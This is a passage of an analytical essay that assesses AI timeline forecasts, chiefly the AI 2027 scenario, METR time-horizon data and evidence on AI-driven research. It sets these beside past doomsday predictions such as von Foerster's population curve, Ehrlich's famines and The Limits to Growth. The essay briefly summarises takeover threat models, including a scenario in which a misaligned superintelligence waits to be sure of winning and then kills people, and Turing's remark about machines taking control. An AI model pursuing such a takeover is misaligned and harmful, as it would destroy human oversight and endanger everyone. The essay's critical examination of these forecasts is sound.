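The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in about December 2028, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still produced a median of 2035. titotal also found that two different accelerating curves fit METR's data well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

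titotal found other problems too. The authors had drawn a curve through AI scores on the research-engineering tasks, but the simulation did not use it and relied on dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend did not come from the model at all.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. They withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration but defended the rest, arguing that data alone cannot settle when AI will automate coding, so any forecast needs judgement. They still considered their model the best available. Lifland had already revised it, giving new medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25% to 40% chance of automated coding by the end of 2027. He said that ruling out built-in acceleration would lower that chance considerably but leave it above 10%. In *Analyzing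 A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi was grateful for the substance of the criticism but objected to its tone.

titotal was right about the most important point. The model turns its authors' guesses into dates consistently, but it gives little independent reason to believe those guesses. This doesn't show that the dates are wrong, and a sceptic who predicts 2050 also has to guess how the trend will bend.

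### How the scenario has done so far

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable things ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the other predictions were on schedule.

They got this figure by estimating a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They grouped the predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

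The accuracy of individual predictions varies a good deal. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

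METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the model, or 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph. The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They explain at the AI Futures Project, in a reply to a reader, that their estimate for late 2025 is about the same as their earlier estimate for the start of that year. One of the graders made the same point at Second Thoughts and added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

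In July 2026 the authors changed the 65% to "more like 75%", and in August they put the pace at 70–90%. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Unnamed sources told Axios in September that OpenAI's yearly revenue was near $70 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

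The authors published a spreadsheet of their results, so outsiders can check individual scores, and some have disputed them. But the authors assigned the overall grade themselves, and it depends on categories they chose after seeing the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a separate survey of forecasters. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than the others, and forecasters as a whole predicted scores that were too high. But they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

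The scenario's superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At the graded pace, 65% of the scenario's, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so their adjusted dates run from mid-2028 for automated coding to mid-2030 for superintelligence. These dates assume that the pace of 2025 is a good guide to progress once AI does most of the research, which is the part of the scenario with the least evidence behind it.

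### The authors' later dates and AI 2040

The forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier again. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced their old model. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI along the way. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

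Three months later the team's main estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity (2026). METR's newer measurements were one reason for the change. The milestone was now the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by more than a year in three months is not precise enough to support a deadline as exact as 2030.

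In 2026 the team also published AI 2040, a second scenario that Kokotajlo described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July as a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In it, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. Even in this slower scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The 2040 date is not Kokotajlo's new forecast, because it depends on a treaty that nobody has signed.

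### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters give much later dates, though often for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

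Those medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%, so an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. The institute thinks recent test results show that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from such differences in definition:

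| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coding | 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coding | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coding | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, main estimate | April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
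| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Some people who take the dangers seriously also reject the earliest dates. Anthropic had predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, gave this about a 6% chance but praised the company for making a prediction at all.

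Sceptics have made checkable predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The break-ins of summer 2026 put the first prediction in doubt, but the second could still prove right. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He may be right, but AI could automate much of AI research before it qualifies as AGI.

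### What METR can still measure

METR's measurements are the best evidence that AI is quickly becoming capable of longer pieces of work. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, and others later estimated a doubling time of roughly four months.

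An AI with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace somebody for 12 hours, because the test tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, which many real jobs lack. The AI also fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. The horizon is much shorter when the AI has to succeed more often. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025, it was about an hour at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

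In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. This makes AI 2027 hard to test, because a typical run of the model that matches the scenario's dates has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from 15 minutes in March 2025 takes nearly nine doublings in 21 months, or one every ten weeks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would bring it to only about eight hours by the end of 2026. The scenario could therefore match METR's 2025 data and still be much too fast, because its curve becomes steeper later.

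### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster progress becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra work the next one needs. Suppose a better AI makes research 10% faster. If the next improvement needs 5% more work than the last, it takes less time and progress accelerates. If it needs 20% more work, it takes longer and progress slows, even though AI is doing more of the research.

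Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is doing more of their own programming and research. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026. It also says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised the work and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

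Writing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers slower. Those tools are now badly out of date, and Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding output. But AI 2027 argues that even a real doubling would speed up AI research as a whole by much less, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar bottleneck in software generally, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but finished releases by only 30%.

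In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents open-ended research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the failure suggests that AI was still weak at judging what to investigate and what counts as an answer. In the AI 2027 scenario, machines overcome this weakness between March and August 2027.

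If a strong self-improvement loop had already begun, AI progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The average since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year, so progress is fast but has not clearly accelerated. In September 2026, technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and argued that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on the company's test of real research tasks. But the early stages of a loop could fail to show up in an index like Epoch's, especially if the companies' best systems are not yet public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

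The evidence supports his statement if it means that AI now does a substantial share of the work. It does not yet show that the process is getting faster or could continue without people. That could change by 2028, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the short dates, even though they are not established.

### From a date for superintelligence to a date for extinction

Even in AI 2027, superintelligence arrives two and a half years before people die. If it arrived in mid-2029, as the 65% pace suggests, and the rest of the scenario took as long as it does in AI 2027, the deaths would come around the end of 2031. An AI could act sooner than the one in the scenario, which waits unusually long to be sure of winning, but it would still need time to build robots and factories.

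The scenario's two endings have the same dates for automated coding and for the AI researcher that follows it, so a reader could accept every date up to October 2027 and expect either ending. Whether everybody dies depends on one committee's vote and on whether researchers can then give a superintelligence the aims they intend. Which ending to expect therefore depends on the argument about misalignment that Yudkowsky and Soares make and their critics dispute, and faster progress in coding does not settle that argument.

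Anyone who already accepts some of that argument should think faster progress makes extinction by a given deadline more likely. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 10% to 30%. Someone who thinks it would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone before the deadline should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 5% to 15%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should raise theirs from 0.1% to 0.3%. The two could agree about when every kind of AI will arrive and still give estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of fifty.

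## Earlier predictions that technology or population growth would end civilisation

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. If the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, the formula predicted that it would become infinite on the date in the title. The blogger titotal's main complaint about the AI 2027 model, 65 years later, was that its curve also reaches infinity on a fixed date.

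### The population curve

A population that grows by the same percentage every year becomes enormous but stays finite. Von Foerster's team thought human growth worked differently, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They assumed that the percentage itself rises with the population. Twice as many people then grow about twice as fast, and the curve becomes a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With the constants given in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the formula is:

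population in year t = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bracket contains the number of years left, and halving it roughly doubles the population. From 1960 the first doubling would take about 34 years, the second 17 and the third 8. The actual figures below come from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, which gives the years in which the population passed each billion. The figure for 2000 comes from Population Matters' *World population*.

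| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 billion | About 4 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | Just under 8 billion |

For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still ahead in 1994, half-way to the deadline, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

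But annual population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data. Under the formula, it would have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth fell below the predicted rate in the second half of the 1970s, and the population stayed above the forecast only because it had grown faster than predicted in earlier years. Population totals therefore made the forecast look accurate long after the growth rate had stopped rising.

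The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people died, especially children. Once nearly every child survives, that source of growth is largely used up, and there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. People also came to want smaller families. From about May 2025, the formula would have required the population to double in less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Javier Birchenall, an economist quoted in the same article, says the mistake was to treat a temporary change as a universal law, and warns against doing the same with today's falling birth rates or with progress in AI.

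Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that this hyperbola fits population only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a curve that rose much more slowly. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko himself then forecasts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084. In the data he used, the world had 8.06 billion people in 2023, and it adds about 69 million a year, so the population probably passed his predicted peak around the end of 2025.

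TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster used the equation to warn of trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. He did not believe that the population would become infinite. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, which might include heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

The exact date was partly a joke. The calculation gave mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) reports that von Foerster picked an ominous day, Friday the 13th, which would also be his 115th birthday.

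On 13 November 2026, the預predicted doomsday, about 8.3 billion people were alive. That day, researchers met in Vienna for a conference that Yakovenko had organised. The programme, Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Many attendees laughed at the old prediction, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

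*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) defends the article as a prediction that the old pattern of growth would soon end, which it did. This is a fair account of what von Foerster intended, but it is a much easier prediction to get right, because no population can follow a curve that leads to an infinite number of people. He also expected society to need a deliberate mechanism to control population, whereas in most countries birth rates fell largely because people wanted fewer children.

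### Ehrlich's famines and the bet on metals

Von Foerster's article accepted that technology would keep feeding everyone until there was no room left. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, expected food to run out first. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne in 1968, said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Hektoen International). Ehrlich said it was already too late to prevent the famines, whereas von Foerster had described what would happen if nothing changed.

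He reasoned from population growth and the state of world farming, without a formal model. Famines followed in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, where war and government policy were often to blame. They killed millions of people over the decade, far fewer than the hundreds of millions he had predicted. Plant breeders had already developed wheat and rice that yielded far more with fertiliser and irrigation, and India had a record wheat harvest in the year the book came out.

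Ehrlich also said "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. According to Big Think's *Fear of AI is this century's overpopulation scare* (2023), he continued to believe he had only got the dates wrong. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's population predictions were wrong. And harmful*, points out that many governments now want people to have more babies.

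The economist Julian Simon believed that people would keep finding new supplies of raw materials, or substitutes for them. In 1980 he made a bet with Ehrlich and two colleagues, who chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the metals had lost about 58% of their value.

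Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich agreed in advance on the metals, the date and the payment, which left less room for argument than the later bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker on a biological disaster. But metal prices swing widely for reasons unrelated to population, such as recessions. Economists who reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Simon's win was therefore partly luck, and it had little to do with famine, so the failure of Ehrlich's famine prediction is much better evidence against him.

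### What *The Limits to Growth* projected

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge, partly because many people remember a prediction it did not make. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international think-tank. Their computer model linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", which assumed the world would go on behaving as it had, resource shortages caused industry and then population to decline during the twenty-first century. In other runs, where people limited births and industrial growth early enough, there was no collapse. The team concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends of 1972 continued unchanged.

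Critics often retell this as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. The confusion comes from a table of known reserves. At the 1972 rate of use, oil would have lasted 31 years. If use grew by 3.9% a year, it would last only 20:

years until exhaustion = ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) ÷ 0.039 ≈ 20

*The Limits to Growth* allowed for undiscovered oil by also calculating how long five times the known reserves would last. The answer was 155 years at a constant rate of use, but only about 50 if use kept growing. The calculation was meant to show that large new discoveries add surprisingly little time when demand grows exponentially.

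Some people who take the warning in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) seriously make it more exact than it was. Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026) includes a summary of the book's standard run in which industrial output peaks around 2020 and population between 2025 and 2030. *The Limits to Growth* deliberately left the vertical scales off its graphs and kept the dates vague so that readers would notice the general shape of the curves rather than particular numbers.

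Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industry, considers the book refuted. He argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that food, metals and fuels are far more abundant than in 1972 and that rich countries have mostly solved their pollution problems. In *Apocalypse Then, Now—and Future?*, however, Taylor (2020) counts scores of studies since 1972 that predict widespread collapse unless people change course drastically.

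So far, the evidence on resources favours Landau-Taylor. But the book's deadline is 2072, and a good match with the data up to now would not prove it right either. Runs that end in collapse and runs that level off both begin with decades of growth, so it is hard to distinguish them using early data. A lasting fall in world industrial output and population before 2050 would be strong evidence for the standard run. If both were still growing in the 2070s, the standard run would have been wrong.

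### Bombers, nuclear weapons and grey goo

According to Landau-Taylor, the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation arose after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. He was extrapolating from the last war to one with better aircraft. Bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo in the Second World War, but they destroyed far less of civilisation than Baldwin had predicted. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, mostly with bullets and shells. Within about a decade, Tokyo had more people than before the war.

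In a lecture to American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that unless the great powers agreed to restrict nuclear arms, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years, and some of the bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty, reasoning that if enough countries had enough weapons, some would eventually explode through accident, folly or madness.

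China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed the year before to stop testing above ground, but the arms race continued, so most of Snow's condition was met. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. By the end of 1970 nobody had set off a nuclear weapon except in a test.

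Snow had good reason to worry about accidents, but no good reason to be certain that one would happen by 1970. If a certainty means at least a 95% chance over ten years, the chance of an explosion would have to be at least about 26% in each year. Ten years without an explosion is therefore strong evidence against Snow's prediction, but almost no evidence against a danger of 1% a year. A danger of that size would still be alarming, yet ten years would pass without an explosion about 90% of the time.

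Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be. In the 1980s some warned that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Landau-Taylor thinks evidence from real fires has undermined this theory of nuclear winter, and cites Canadian wildfire smoke that cleared faster in 2017 than the models predicted. But researchers who studied the same smoke also found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted it higher, as the theory requires. Nobody has been able to test how much soot a burning city would send up.

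Grey goo is a scenario from a 1986 book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, in which microscopic machines that could copy themselves might escape and consume all living things. Drexler described it as a danger to avoid and gave it neither a date nor a probability, so it was not a prediction in the same sense. To illustrate how fast the machines could multiply, he imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Its numbers would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2^36, or nearly 69 billion. The calculation assumes unlimited energy and raw materials.

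Grey goo became a media event after Prince Charles asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to look into nanotechnology, according to TechCentral.ie, though he had never used the phrase. The society reported in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too distant for regulators to worry about, and paid more attention to whether tiny manufactured particles might be toxic. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never coined the term "grey goo". The review gave regulators good reason to leave grey goo out of the regulations of 2004, but it did not prove that such machines were impossible.

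### Warnings that people acted on

People prevented some of the predicted disasters. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Their warning rested on laboratory chemistry. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later and have since ended almost all production of the gases.

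The ozone layer is recovering, and the United Nations expects it to return to its 1980 level over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. That result depends on a model, but decades of measurements show that the ozone began to recover after the gases declined.

Landau-Taylor lists ozone loss and acid rain among the problems that the normal operation of industry solved. He also says that most wealthy countries made cleaning up pollution compulsory, which seems more important. Companies invented substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer and filters for their chimneys, but they had little reason to use them everywhere until the law required it.

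Warnings about acid rain were partly right. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations was making lakes and soils acidic, and countries in Europe and North America passed laws to reduce it. American power stations now emit over 90% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990, and many lakes have slowly improved. But some of the warnings were exaggerated. In 1981 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich said that the first large forests would die within five years and were past saving. They were still standing in 1986, before most German power stations had fitted the equipment that a 1983 regulation required. The clean-up therefore cannot explain why his prediction failed, though it probably prevented much later damage.

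Some people expected the year 2000 bug to cause power cuts, bank failures and a breakdown of society when the date changed on 1 January 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day.

Sceptics say that most of this money was wasted, since Italy and Russia did much less and also came through safely. Supporters reply that such countries relied less on computers, and that latecomers could use fixes that software suppliers had already made for other customers. Some unrepaired faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results for the risk of Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many failures of that size. There is little evidence that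 they saved civilisation, because if they had, the countries that did least would have suffered much more than they did.

### A warning that came true

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned governments that a pandemic of a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from its indirect effects.

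The board was right about the kind of disease and about how badly prepared countries were, though it had not foreseen this particular outbreak or given a date, and the virus was less deadly than the one it described. It could also point to earlier influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while people predicting famine or nuclear war on a new scale had no such record. Many experts had given similar warnings for years. In 2016 the British government had rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that hospitals and care homes would not cope, but it did not publish the report until 2020.

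The alarm over swine flu may have made people in France less willing to listen to later warnings. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine but vaccinated only about six million people. The flu turned out to be mild, and critics ridiculed the health minister for wasting money. Over the next decade France let its stockpile of masks shrink, and in early 2020 it did not have enough for the Covid-19 pandemic.

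### Whether the predictions share a pattern

Landau-Taylor thinks popular fears of technological doom all develop in much the same way. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then make a looser argument that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread the frightening version and leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

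*The Limits to Growth* fits this account very well. Ehrlich fits only its last part, because he was both the expert and the populariser, and his most famous sentence had no caveats to leave out. Landau-Taylor himself counts grey goo among the fears that never really caught on.

Landau-Taylor's pattern fits the warnings that people acted on less well. Concern about ozone faded after a treaty dealt with the cause, and fear of the year 2000 bug could not last for decades because everybody knew the date. The pandemic warnings never became a popular obsession, and they came true. The pattern describes well how some fears spread and fade, but he chose his examples from fears that became popular, and popularity has little to do with whether a warning is correct. He accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own technical merits.

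Counting famous warnings doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong, because people retell spectacular failures but soon lose interest in dangers that engineers quietly removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are sound and 60 are wrong. If people remember half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the sound ones, they will remember 30 wrong warnings and 4 sound ones. Only about 12% of the warnings they remember will be sound, compared with 40% of all the warnings issued. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake if they remember the warnings about the ozone layer but forget Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine.

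Several of the cases contain more than one claim, so the table sorts the claims separately.

| Claim | Basis | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air power will wipe out European civilisation in the next war (Baldwin, 1932) | Extrapolation from the First World War | Bombing destroyed cities, but civilisation survived | Wrong model of the scale |
| Population becomes infinite in 2026 if growth continues as before (von Foerster, 1960) | Curve fitted to past population | Growth slowed from the 1960s | Wrong model |
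| Nuclear bombs will certainly go off by 1970 without an arms agreement (Snow, 1960) | Judgement about accidents and madness | Only tests | Wrong model |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich, 1968) | Judgement about food and population | Millions died in famines | Wrong model |
| Large German forests will die by 1986 (Ulrich, 1981) | Soil science and judgement | They survived, before most of the clean-up | Wrong model |
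| Chlorofluorocarbons will destroy the ozone layer (Molina and Rowland, 1974) | Laboratory chemistry | A treaty ended almost all production | Averted by action |
| Sulphur pollution will go on damaging lakes and soils | Field measurements | Laws cut emissions | Largely averted by action |
| Computers will fail in 2000 | Inspection of software | Few failures after extensive repairs | Partly averted; how much is disputed |
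| Unchanged growth leads to decline by 2072 (*The Limits to Growth*, 1972) | Computer model | Population and industry still growing | Still open |
| A nuclear war could cause worldwide famine | Climate models | No nuclear war since 1945 | Still open |
| Self-copying machines could consume living things (Drexler, 1986) | Thought experiment | Nobody has built one | Still open, with no date |
| A respiratory pandemic could kill tens of millions (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019) | Earlier pandemics | COVID-19 killed about 15 million in two years | Borne out, with a lower death toll |

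## Earlier predictions about thinking machines, by believers and sceptics

Several of the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Those deadlines have passed, and people who doubt today's warnings often cite these predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts for Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, and found that some of the famous forecasters had claimed less than people now remember. Many of the sceptics' predictions about AI have also failed.

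### From Turing to *Life* magazine

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed a machine takeover on BBC radio. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control "at some stage". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. A 2026 column at TechCentral.ie lists Turing's talk among overblown panics about new technology and remarks that "We're still here". But Turing's forecast has centuries left to run, so 75 years of survival are little evidence against it.

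I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave dates for thinking machines and kept changing them. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the hard part would be to match a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. He thought people could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one.

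In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Every one of these dates was too early. Good's 1965 forecast claimed only a better than even chance, so its failure alone would be weak evidence of bias, but four forecasts that were all too early suggest a real one. Good was not predicting doom. He opened his essay by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, though he added elsewhere that it would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it. His "intelligence explosion" is now called recursive self-improvement.

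Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs where machines would have the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a machine with human-level intelligence. That is a fair point about Simon's view of employment, but the prediction was about what machines could technically do, and it was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

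The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, as expecting a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach made other mistakes in the article. He misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

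Minsky's signed predictions were optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that prediction had failed by the late 1990s. He later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought it would take between four and four hundred years, a range so wide that the forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981, after the early optimism had collapsed.

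Many of their colleagues expected a longer wait. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Machines had not reached that level by 2022, so the first two groups, nearly six in ten respondents, were too optimistic, and the largest group was right to expect a wait of more than 50 years.

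### Vinge's deadline of 2030

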